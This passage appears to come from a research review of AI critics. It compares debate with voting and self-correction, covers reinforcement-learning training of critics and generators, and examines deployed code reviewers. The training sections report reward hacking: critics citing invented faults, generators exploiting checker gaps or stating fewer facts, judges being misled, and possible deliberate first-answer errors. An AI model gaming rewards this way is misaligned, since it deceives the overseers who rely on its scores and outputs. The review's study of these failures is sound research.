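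Even with the same number of answers, debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because each agent had to read the others' answers in every round. It took 1.6 times as long.

During the exchanges, agents changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. But nine independent answers produced at least as much improvement.

In a separate test with ten teams of three different models, almost all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. A vote before any discussion was right 84.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange and stayed between 87.0% and 87.5% over the next three rounds. The first exchange doubled the number of calls from three to six, so even that gain was not measured at equal cost.

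One objection to many debate experiments is that copies of the same model gain little from debating each other. In *Social Reasoning in Machines*, Pecher (2026) argues that most studies use similar agents and encourage them to cooperate, which removes the pressure that should expose weak arguments. Pecher reports that suitably diverse teams answered questionnaires more accurately.

Ferreira and colleagues tested the value of diversity with 80 teams, each made up of three different models. Debate was right 88.4% of the time, compared with 89.4% for a vote among nine answers from the same three models, a small but statistically significant difference. Debate won in a few cases, such as by 2.8 points on MMLU for one kind of four-model team, but with so many comparisons some of these wins may be due to chance. Mixing models often helped, but voting was enough to get the benefit. The agents followed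 a standard cooperative procedure, so the experiment does not fully answer Pecher's objection.

Technical faults can easily distort such a comparison. In some debates, the transcript became too long for the model's context window, so agents returned empty answers that counted as wrong. Fixing this reduced debate's apparent deficit against voting from 1.8 points to almost zero. On a set of difficult science questions, a setting limited how long some models could reason, which hurt independent answers more than debate. When Ferreira and colleagues removed the limit, debate's 3.2-point lead became a 0.6-point deficit, but neither difference was statistically significant.

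### Revising alone or with others

In debate, an agent both reads other agents' work and gets another chance to think. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, separated these effects by comparing two conditions. In both, ten copies of a model answered a question and revised twice before voting. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasoning. In isolated self-correction, each copy saw only its own previous answer.

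On 100 hard questions from MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B was right 57.3% of the time with a single answer, 60.7% with debate and 66.7% with isolated self-correction. Debate used 17,401 tokens per question, compared with 6,170 for self-correction. Agreement between copies of the model was higher after debate (90.1%) than after self-correction (81.7%), so a developer who treated agreement as a sign of reliability would have chosen the less accurate method.

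In a third condition, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave the copies reasoning from unrelated problems. Qwen was right 65.0% of the time on the same questions, so the irrelevant text did less harm than the other copies' attempts at the actual problem. The unrelated text was not a pure placebo, because it was still coherent reasoning and may have helped.

Self-correction scored higher than debate with all three models, both on these questions and on a set of mathematics problems, though the differences for Llama-3.1-8B were not statistically significant. Agents saw at most 140 tokens of each other's reasoning, which may have removed the useful part of an argument and affected the size of the gap. The published margins of error for the MMLU questions correspond to about 300 answers, which suggests that the researchers counted three runs of each question as independent evidence. That would make the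 results look more certain than they are.

### Results that favor interaction

Other comparisons are more favorable to debate. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) tested a procedure closer to a critic, in which two agents criticized and revised answers over three rounds and a moderator gave the verdict. They compared it with a single answer and with a vote among three answers, limiting each method to 960 generated tokens per question.

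| Test and model | One answer | Three votes | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue, Ministral 3 8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K, Ministral 3 8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Critique and revision ranked first only for Llama on MuSiQue, where each question requires combining several facts. The methods had the same limit, but on MuSiQue a typical debate used 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, while a typical vote used only 26 to 117. A larger vote might have done as well. Voting can also be an unfair baseline. Ministral's vote did much worse on GSM8K than its single answer, probably because the sampling was too random for arithmetic.

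The question-by-question results for Llama on MuSiQue suggest that criticism is better used on questions where the votes disagree. Overall, debate corrected 47 of the vote's wrong answers and replaced 37 of its right answers with wrong ones. On the 74 questions where all three votes differed, it corrected 16 answers and introduced only two errors. On the 127 where the votes were unanimous, it corrected 17 and introduced 18 errors.

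A system could therefore vote first and run a debate only when all three answers differ. This rule beat the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, though neither gain was statistically significant. It also skips debate on unanimous mistakes, which a vote can't fix. In Hu and colleagues' table, unanimous mistakes make up 17 of the 47 cases where debate helped, or about 36%. They write that the share is two-thirds, which is correct only if it includes two-to-one splits.

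Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, used debate to infer unstated product features, such as shape, from pictures and titles. Every model they list did better after debating a copy of itself than it did alone. For GPT-4o, the F1 score rose by 0.2% to 3%, depending on product type. The gains came in the first one or two rounds, and later rounds added nothing. Their experiments include a majority-vote control, but the results by product type compare debate only with a single answer, so those gains could come from the extra model calls.

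Which method wins may also depend on the budget. Qian cites equal-budget comparisons by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026) in which debate or other ways of combining answers won at some budgets and majority voting won at others. A result found with nine calls may therefore not hold with three or 90.

### What these results mean for a dedicated critic

The debate results show that extra attempts can explain a large improvement, so a system with a critic should also have to beat a vote among repeated attempts. They do not show that a critic would fail that test. Debaters in these experiments usually solve the same problem with the same information, and their final answers count equally. A critic examines the generator's work, may have tools the generator lacks, and can change the result without winning a vote.

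Some outputs are also hard to vote on, because two correct programs can have completely different text and two good essays won't match. For code, a developer can run several versions on the same inputs and choose the most common behavior. For an essay, the baseline might be several drafts and a judge that picks one, with the judge's compute included in the total.

Assigning a model the role of critic can lead it to abandon correct answers. Hu and colleagues prompted Llama to give a reason its answer might be wrong and then decide whether to change or keep it. On the 127 MuSiQue questions with unanimous votes, the model changed its answer every time, even though about half of the answers had been right. Hu and colleagues caution that the prompt's wording may have caused this, so the result does not show that every self-critique prompt fails.

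Ferreira and colleagues found that giving small models a persona lowered accuracy, by as much as 7.3 points on common sense when the three personas were very similar. The loss was smaller for more capable models. Their 50 personas included a skeptic who always argues against the majority, but also a pirate captain and a Zen master who speaks in riddles, so the size of the loss is weak evidence of how much an ordinary critic prompt would affect accuracy.

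A fair test of a critic would need several comparisons on the same tasks:

| Alternative to the critic | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| One unreviewed answer | Whether the whole system helps, including its extra calls |
| A vote, or a choice among several drafts, at the same cost | Whether criticism is a better use of the budget than more attempts |
| The generator revising alone for the same number of rounds | Whether a separate critic adds anything to revision |
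| A neutral reviewer in the critic's place | Whether the adversarial instruction helps |

None of the experiments described so far includes all four. The test should measure the tokens each method uses, including those it reads, because methods with the same limit or number of calls can use very different amounts. The methods should also have the same resources. If the critic can run code, the baseline should be able to run code when choosing among its drafts, and if the critic is a stronger model, that model should also contribute to the vote. Researchers should report separately how many wrong answers each method corrects and how many right answers it spoils.

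### Disagreement that leaves the answer unchanged

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether models respond to each other's arguments, but transcripts can if researchers record each model's answer as well as what it writes. Qian recorded both for committees of two or three models, including versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Because these questions have no right answers, the study measures whether models change their answers, but not whether debate makes them more accurate.

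Before each reply, Qian gave the model a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground, and the hostile one was to test the other position and agree only for a substantive reason. The model then wrote the reply, rated its agreement with the message it was answering, and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other models received only the reply.

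Depending on the committee, the models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. An outside model that read the replies without seeing the models' own ratings gave the same rating 82% to 92% of the time, so the change appeared in the text as well.

But the models rarely changed their answers, keeping their original choice in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons at the end of a debate. This range covers all the debates, with no separate result for hostile ones, because the instructions varied from one reply to the next.

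Sharp criticism can leave a model's answer unchanged. In one exchange, two models completely disagreed with the statement that a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. One, instructed to be hostile, attacked two of the other's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. The other accepted both corrections and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer.

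Qian also ran a test that resembles a prosecutor role. One model was secretly instructed to always oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The share of responses that reported leaning toward disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share in which the responding model changed its answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

When models in committees drawn from a single model family reported strong agreement with a mild objection, they changed their answers every time. In mixed committees, they did so 55% of the time. Each figure rests on 20 cases or fewer. Qian suggests that changes were rare overall because the models all had the same information, and recommends giving them different information or tools. A critic could, for example, run the code and report the result instead of only arguing about it.

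### Right answers abandoned under discussion

When questions have known answers, researchers can count the changes that make an answer worse. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often an agent gave up a right answer, and how often it corrected a wrong one, after reading other agents' reasoning. By the earlier formula, the break-even accuracy is the correction rate divided by the sum of the two rates.

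| Test and model | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even accuracy | Accuracy of a single answer | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 53.7% | 62.0% |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 46.0% | 45.0% |
| Hard mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 25.6% | 58.8% |
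| Hard mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 24.7% | 20.7% |
| Hard mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 19.7% | 39.3% |

*Break-even accuracy is calculated from the published rates.*

As the rates predict, debate beat a single answer in the four cases where the model started below its break-even point and did worse in the two where it started above. The figures need not match exactly, because the rates describe individual agents and the final column describes a vote.

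The worst case was Ministral on mathematics, where the copies abandoned 70% of their right answers. At least one of the ten copies had the right answer at the end of the debate for 53.0% of the problems, but the group chose it for only 20.7%. The copies agreed with each other less after debate than after revising alone, so simple conformity does not explain the result. Bertalanič and Fortuna think the extra text disrupted the model's reasoning. Conformity better explains the results for Qwen and Llama, whose copies agreed more after debate than after revising alone but were no more accurate.

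These rates don't show how many right answers the agents would have abandoned if the system had simply asked them again. Part of the 70% may be ordinary instability, although Ministral's 48.3% accuracy when revising alone suggests that the other agents' text caused much of the loss. Bertalanič and Fortuna also cite work by Wynn and colleagues in which accuracy fell during debate, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents gave up right answers under pressure from other agents.

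Qian's models rarely changed their answers, while these smaller models often did. The two studies used different models and different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the models or the questions account for the gap.

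## Training with critics

Training can change how often a critic raises false objections and how often a generator fixes its mistakes or abandons correct answers. Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The reward is an imperfect measure of quality, so a model may learn to score higher without doing better work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. The form it takes depends on which component is being trained.

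| Component in training | What usually earns the reward | How it can earn the reward without better work |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Reaching the correct verdict | Guessing, or rejecting a faulty output because of an invented fault |
| Generator | Getting the critic's approval | Writing what the critic fails to question |
| Both, against each other | For the critic, faults that an outside checker confirms; for the generator, outputs in which it confirms none | Exploiting the checker's mistakes, or writing less so that there is less to attack |

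### Rewarding a critic for more than its verdict

The simplest reward for a critic depends only on whether its verdict was right. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that a random guess between two verdicts is right half the time, so many critiques with bad reasoning earn full reward. For example, a critic that rejects the faulty averaging function because "division drops the remainder" earns as much as one that recognizes that the function fails on an empty list. Guessing helps a generator much less, because it rarely reaches the right answer to a mathematics problem by luck.

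Other methods reward the critic for what its critique achieves. *ProCrit* (2026), a system that detects sarcasm in posts with pictures, sends the critic's feedback to a fixed copy of the generator and gives no credit for feedback that brings no visible improvement. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* rewards the critic only if the weakness is real, the generator acts on the feedback, and the aspect the critic complained about improves. A better final answer alone is not enough, because the generator might have improved it anyway. Training alternates between the critic and the generator so that the feedback remains usable by the current generator.

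### DeepSeekMath-V2 and checking the checker

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a checker for mathematical proofs, which they call a verifier. It lists the faults in a proof and then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors and 0 if it has a fatal flaw. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs on the same scale. With *s* for the expert's score and *s′* for the verifier's, the reward was:

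1 − |*s′* − *s*|

This discourages the verifier from reporting nonexistent errors in a correct proof, because it would then score the proof too low. But if the proof is flawed, the verifier can score it 0, identify a sound step as the error, and still earn full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a second checker, the *meta-verifier*. It reads the proof and the verifier's report, and judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of reports to provide its training data. The verifier's reward then became a product:

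correct format × accuracy of the score × quality of the report

A correct score backed by invented faults now earns little or nothing. On proofs set aside for validation, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier thus appears to have improved the verifier's reasons, as intended. However, the meta-verifier also produced both quality figures, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Part of the rise could therefore come from reports better suited to the meta-verifier rather than from fewer invented faults. Experts would need to grade the same reports to distinguish the two.

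Because testing an objection is easier than finding one, Shao and colleagues could also use the meta-verifier to label new proofs without people. The verifier analyzed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a fault. A proof received a low score if enough of those reports held up, and a perfect score if none did. This process replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in quality checks. If every analysis misses a fault, however, the flawed proof enters the training data with a perfect score, and the next verifier is trained on that wrong label.

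Shao and colleagues trained the generator on the verifier's scores. They had noticed that when the generator wrote a proof and assessed it in one go, it tended to label the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore based 76% of the reward on the proof and 24% on the self-assessment. A worthless proof earns nothing if the generator rates it perfect, but can still earn 0.24 if the generator accurately explains what is wrong with it.

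Human experts graded the finished proofs, so the final results do not depend on the verifier's judgments. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It used a very large search that started from 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof. The results support the procedure as a whole, but they do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

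### Generators that learn what a critic misses

A critic that accepts a wrong output during ordinary use causes one error. If its approval is used as a reward, the same mistake also trains the generator to produce more outputs of that kind. Li and colleagues argue that this matters most when the generator is weak, because failures then outnumber successes. At the rates they measured, if an agent succeeds at 20% of its attempts, 66% of the attempts approved under the adviser prompt would be real successes, compared with 77% under the stricter critic prompt. If the agent succeeds half the time, the figures would be 89% and 93%. But a stricter critic can also reject too many successes, which leaves the agent little to learn from.

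The critic's errors can also become more common as training proceeds. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. A verifier compared each answer with a checklist for that question, and the reward was the weighted share of checklist items the verifier credited. A panel of three frontier models applied the same checklist but had no influence on training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated how many of the verifier's newly credited items all three panel models rejected.

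| Verifier used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

*Share of newly credited checklist items that all three panel models rejected.*

With the weaker verifier, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false by the panel's standard. Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its highest score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, even though its reward kept rising. The model trained with the stronger verifier was still improving at the end.

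Both verifiers credited answers that met only part of a requirement, read claims into answers that never stated them, and accepted text that was on topic but did not make the required point. The stronger verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors. The panel is not ground truth either, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other.

Better verification also could not make up for gaps in the checklist. Even with the stronger verifier, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges who did not use it preferred the model before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. A critic that asks a fixed set of questions does not train the generator to avoid faults those questions don't cover.

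*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided the need for a panel by using a task where a program can calculate the true quality of every answer. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model must explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. Because there are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, a program can work out exactly which features mattered.

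The model's explanations scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning. Training on the exact measure raised this to an average of 0.871. One of the imperfect checks tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, and did not penalize irrelevant ones. Training on that check raised the model's score on it to 0.940, but the model's true score fell to 0.667. The explanations had filled up with irrelevant features, and one named eight features where three were enough.

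A second imperfect check tested only whether the model stated the decision correctly. The model almost always did, so its answers all earned the same reward and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. Training against a language model judge did no harm here, so such training does not always lead to reward hacking. The incomplete check did damage in all ten repeat runs, but the amount varied, and the evidence comes from small models on one narrow task.

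Ordinary judges have failed on easier material. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a small judge that scored answers to school mathematics problems and could see the correct answer to each. The scores it gave still climbed sharply while the generator's accuracy peaked early, a divergence like the one Zhou found. Regularization, which limits how training changes the model, reduced the problem and let a weaker judge do as well as a stronger judge without regularization.

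These results limit what a developer can conclude from testing a critic on known errors, because the test uses outputs that no generator has adapted to that critic. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test did not accurately reflect its value as a source of rewards, and that some generators learned to mislead judges that were not used in their training. Checking the finished generator with a second model judge is therefore not always enough.

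### ReCrit: a reward for each revision outcome

A generator can also learn how to respond to criticism. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, had a model answer a science question, receive feedback and answer again. The training questions had known answers, so the reward did not depend on a critic's opinion. Each of the four revision outcomes earned a different amount:

| Outcome | Reward |
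|---|---|
| Wrong to right | +1.0 |
| Right to right | +0.6 |
| Wrong to wrong | −0.1 |
| Right to wrong | −1.0 |

A reward based only on the final answer would give a model the same score for keeping a right answer as for correcting a wrong one. It would also score keeping a wrong answer the same as changing a right answer to a wrong one.

The feedback in ReCrit was a fixed message, chosen at random rather than written by a critic that had read the answer. Some messages challenged the answer, some asked the model to verify it, and some agreed with it. None contained information about the question. Because a message's tone did not indicate whether the answer was right, the model could not succeed by always changing its answer when challenged. ReCrit therefore tests whether a model can reconsider sensibly under pressure, which is only part of using a real critique.

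Xu and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to Qwen3.5-9B and averaged the results over chemistry, biomedical and earth science tests:

| Version | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Accuracy after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Reward that separates the four outcomes | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
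| With the amounts listed above | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| With more weight on the second answer | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| With a model that selects the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

*The two middle columns are shares of all questions. Each version includes the parts above it, except that the four-outcome reward replaces the final-answer reward.*

The final-answer reward increased repairs (wrong answers changed to right) and losses (right answers changed to wrong) about equally, so accuracy did not improve. With separate rewards and more weight on the second answer, repairs almost tripled while losses fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Both figures would have moved in the same direction if the model had only become more or less willing to change its answers. However, the published percentages imply about 620 test questions, so losses fell only from roughly 17 answers to ten.

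The last component undid that improvement. It is a separate model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses one. Adding it raised overall accuracy, but the complete system changed 4.6% of answers from right to wrong, more than the original model did. Some of the accuracy gain may come from having another model attempt the question rather than from better use of feedback.

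At the published rates, the formula gives a break-even accuracy of 46% for the original model, 81% before the last component is added and 72% for the complete system. The complete system suits these difficult tests, where the first answer was right less than half the time. If the rates stayed the same for a stronger model, leaving out the last component would give better results above a starting accuracy of about 62%.

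The penalty for staying wrong needs careful tuning. When Xu and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.1, the share of answers that went from wrong to right increased from 3.5% to 5.1%. At 0.4, that share fell sharply and the model abandoned more right answers. The way the reward is calculated partly explains the extra abandoned answers. Suppose a model that drops a wrong answer has a 30% chance of finding the right one. With a penalty of 0.1, switching raises the expected reward only when the first answer has less than about a 17% chance of being right. With a penalty of 0.4, the cutoff rises to about 21%, so the model gains by giving up some answers it would otherwise have kept. This does not explain why the model corrected fewer wrong answers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model overreacts to feedback and changes its answers without enough evidence.

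The reward amounts could also encourage a model to get the first answer wrong on purpose, because it receives more for repairing a wrong answer than for being right twice. ReCrit counters this by applying the reward mainly to the second answer. First-answer accuracy rose slightly for the 9B model and fell by 0.4 to 3 percentage points for a 4B version, so there is no clear sign of deliberate mistakes.

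### Training both against each other

A fixed critic has fixed weaknesses that the generator can exploit, and training the critic as well can remove some of them. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early example from OpenAI, used one large model in two roles on school mathematics problems. The model earned reward for convincing a much smaller verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and wrong ones in the "sneaky" role. In each round, a new verifier learned from solutions by the large model's earlier versions.

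Over several rounds, the sneaky model needed more and more training to fool the verifier. People with 45 seconds per solution also became better at judging the helpful model's work. Training for correct answers alone gave higher accuracy but produced solutions that people struggled to check. However, a verifier as large as the generator did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the sneaky model could easily predict its mistakes. The method also needs problems with known answers.

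*RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic; Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. For each output, the critic names a likely fault, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that breaks a program. An outside validator then checks only that point. If it confirms the fault, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

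For the averaging function, the critic might propose the empty list as input. The validator runs the generator's function and a reference solution on it, and rewards the critic because the results differ. If the critic proposes [0, 10] instead, both return 5, and the critic gets no reward, however well it argues for the fault it has invented.

Wu and colleagues write the objective as:

max over generators, min over critics, of the average of *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*)

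Here *s* is the request, *a* the output and *c* the point the critic chooses to check. *R* is 1 if the output passes the check on that point and 0 if it fails. An output meets every requirement only if it passes the check it is most likely to fail. A perfect critic would always pick that check, and the others would be unnecessary. A real critic sometimes picks a different one, so an output with a reward of 1 may still be incorrect.

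The generator writes ten biographies or eight programs for each request, and the critic raises several objections to each one. Training makes the generator more likely to produce outputs that passed than outputs that failed, and the critic more likely to make objections that were confirmed than ones that were rejected.

Wu and colleagues first tested the method on biographies. FactScore, a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia, served as the validator. They compared RLAC with FactTune-FS, which checks every claim, and with ArmoRM, a reward model that gives each biography one overall score. For eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

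| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct (FactScore) | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | None |
| ArmoRM | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | None |
| FactTune-FS | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

RLAC removed about three-quarters of the incorrect facts and used less than a fifth as many checks as FactTune-FS. Its lead over FactTune-FS in accuracy is much smaller, and it also stated slightly fewer correct facts. In three repeat runs with a smaller Qwen model, RLAC's accuracy averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS's averaged 0.793, so the lead is probably real. RLAC needs fewer outside checks, but it also has to train and run a second language model.

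The gains on programming were modest. RLAC raised an instruction-tuned Qwen coding model's average across nine benchmark scores from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training on a fixed set of tests and 55.3 for a reward model. RLAC ran about 192,000 tests, 41 times fewer than the fixed-test method's 7.86 million. Much of that difference comes from RLAC using 2,000 training problems instead of about 22,000. Wu and colleagues note that running a test takes little compute. The harder problem is that no list of tests can cover every input.

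To test whether the critic needed training, they froze it and trained only the generator. On the eight-sentence biographies, now with the smaller Qwen model, training with the frozen critic gave a slightly higher FactScore than training with the trained one (0.825 versus 0.817). But the generator stated 17.8 correct facts with the frozen critic, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the trained critic. It had partly learned to avoid objections by stating fewer facts, which FactScore does not penalize because it measures only the share of stated facts that are correct.

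The frozen critic showed a similar weakness in the programming experiment. The share of its tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic began to repeat small variations of earlier tests, which the generator had learned to pass. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems, the generator trained with the frozen critic solved only two fewer problems than the one trained with full RLAC (92.1% compared with 93.3%).

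This training requires a reliable validator. When Wu and colleagues replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, the FactScore fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. The validator also has to prevent the critic from earning reward by attributing a false claim to a biography that doesn't contain it, so the system first checks that the claim appears in the sentence the critic cites.

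For code, the validator relies on reference solutions written by another copy of the instruction-tuned Qwen model and filtered with the original tests. If a reference solution and the generator's program share a mistake, the validator will reject the critic's valid objection and reward the faulty program. Using GPT-4o to write the references gave nearly the same average, 56.5, so errors particular to Qwen probably did not produce the gain. The biography results have no comparable check. FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final scores, so any false claim it accepts would count as correct in both.

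## Critics in deployed systems

Several companies now run critics on real work, mostly on *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code that can be accepted ("merged") or declined. Their records show how often a critic comments and how people respond. But nobody has established which changes were faulty, and there is usually no comparable group of changes that no critic reviewed. The records alone therefore aren't enough to calculate a critic's detection rate or net gain.

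### OpenAI's reviewer and the cost of a false alarm

OpenAI trained its coding model, Codex, to review code as well as write it. The reviewer checks every pull request inside the company, and by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside users. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want comments that maximize:

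*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment is then worth posting if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. For a style comment that would save only 6 minutes, the chance has to exceed about 94%. A possible serious bug is therefore worth reporting on fairly weak evidence, but a style problem only when it is almost certain. Developers can shift the threshold with written instructions.

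A critic that supplies training rewards has different priorities from a deployed reviewer. OpenAI lets its training checks be oversensitive and use extra information about the task. A deployed reviewer often has to work out what the developer intended, so OpenAI treats the two as separate jobs.

Many earlier automated code reviewers saw only the changed lines and a little of the surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave GPT-5 access to the whole repository and let it run code. It then caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, which a change in the threshold for reporting problems would not produce alone. Training it specifically for review helped further. This comparison between versions of a critic does not separate the effect of reading the repository from the effect of running code.

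In deployment, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote by itself, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% on human-written code. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on code from its own underlying model. But an error that both the generator and the reviewer miss produces no comment, so it cannot lower the 46% or 53% figure.

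In another, less reassuring test, they gave the reviewer code with known bugs and varied how much computation it could use. It found more of the bugs in human-written code than in Codex's, and its detection rate fell faster on Codex's code as they reduced the computation. The test included only bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and a person had confirmed, so it leaves out any that the earlier reviewer missed.

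### Anthropic's reviewer and findings that nobody marks wrong

Anthropic released Code Review in March 2026, after months of using it internally. Several agents examine a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, according to Anthropic's documentation. A verification step then checks every suspected bug against how the code behaves and discards false positives. The system removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments, but it never approves or blocks a change. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and generally costs $15 to $25.

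Using several finders should catch more bugs but produce more false alarms, which the verification step is meant to remove. That step could also discard real bugs. The launch figures don't include how many suspected bugs verification rejects or how many of those were real.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% before Code Review to 54% afterward. The system reported findings in 84% of changes longer than 1,000 lines and 31% of those shorter than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of its findings as incorrect.

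The rise from 16% to 54% shows that many more changes now get comments. A critic that objected indiscriminately could produce the same rise, although engineers would probably complain about it. The two periods may also differ in other ways, since code per engineer had grown by 200% in a year.

The figure for incorrect findings depends on engineers marking them. In the released product, every comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and thumbs-down means that the finding was "wrong or noisy". Anthropic does not explain whether its internal figure came from the same buttons, or what share of findings anyone rated. If 150 of 1,000 findings were false and engineers marked one in 20 of the false ones, they would mark seven or eight, and the published rate would be under 1% when the true rate was 15%.

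An engineer may also believe a false finding. An engineer who accepts the objection that zeros are missing data, and removes them from the averaging function's list, will not mark that objection as incorrect. To estimate the share of correct findings, experts would have to grade a random sample, including findings that the engineers ignored.

Neither of Anthropic's figures measures missed bugs. If 100 changes contain one bug each and the reviewer correctly reports ten of them, engineers have no false findings to mark, but 90 bugs remain. In one impressive case Anthropic describes, the reviewer caught a one-line change that would have broken a live service's login system. The engineer said afterward that they would not have noticed the problem. The case shows that the reviewer can find serious bugs that people overlook, but not how often it does.

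### What an accepted comment proves

OpenAI's 52.7% and Anthropic's "less than 1%" could describe the same reviewer. Authors might act on about half of its comments, ignore nearly all the others and mark very few as wrong. Other published rates vary even more:

| Source | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments followed by a code change | 52.7% |
| Anthropic | Findings marked incorrect | Under 1% |
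| Company study, 2024 | Comments labeled "resolved" | 73.8% |
| Analysis of several AI reviewers | Comments that developers addressed | 0.9% to 19.2% |

The company study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), followed a tool available to 238 practitioners on ten projects. The last row comes from an analysis cited in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026). In that analysis, developers addressed 60% of human reviewers' comments.

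These rates measure different things. In Anthropic's product, for example, a "resolved" finding may not have been fixed, because developers can dismiss a finding without changing any code by resolving its thread.

A person may also choose which of the critic's comments to post. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of 996 respondents said that they generate review comments with AI and choose which ones to post, while 23% said that they let the tool post them automatically. A rate based on the chosen comments partly reflects the human's judgment as well as the critic's.

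Even with a consistent definition, a reviewer can have a high acceptance rate because it posts few comments. If it posts ten comments and nine are accepted, its rate is 90%. A reviewer with 60 of 100 comments accepted has a lower rate but may have prevented far more bugs. OpenAI's preference for few false alarms probably raises its acceptance rate, but the rate does not reflect the bugs missed as a result.

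Acceptance does show that a comment persuaded someone to act on it. At OpenAI, however, Codex often helps make the change, so the generator may be responding to a critic built on its own model.

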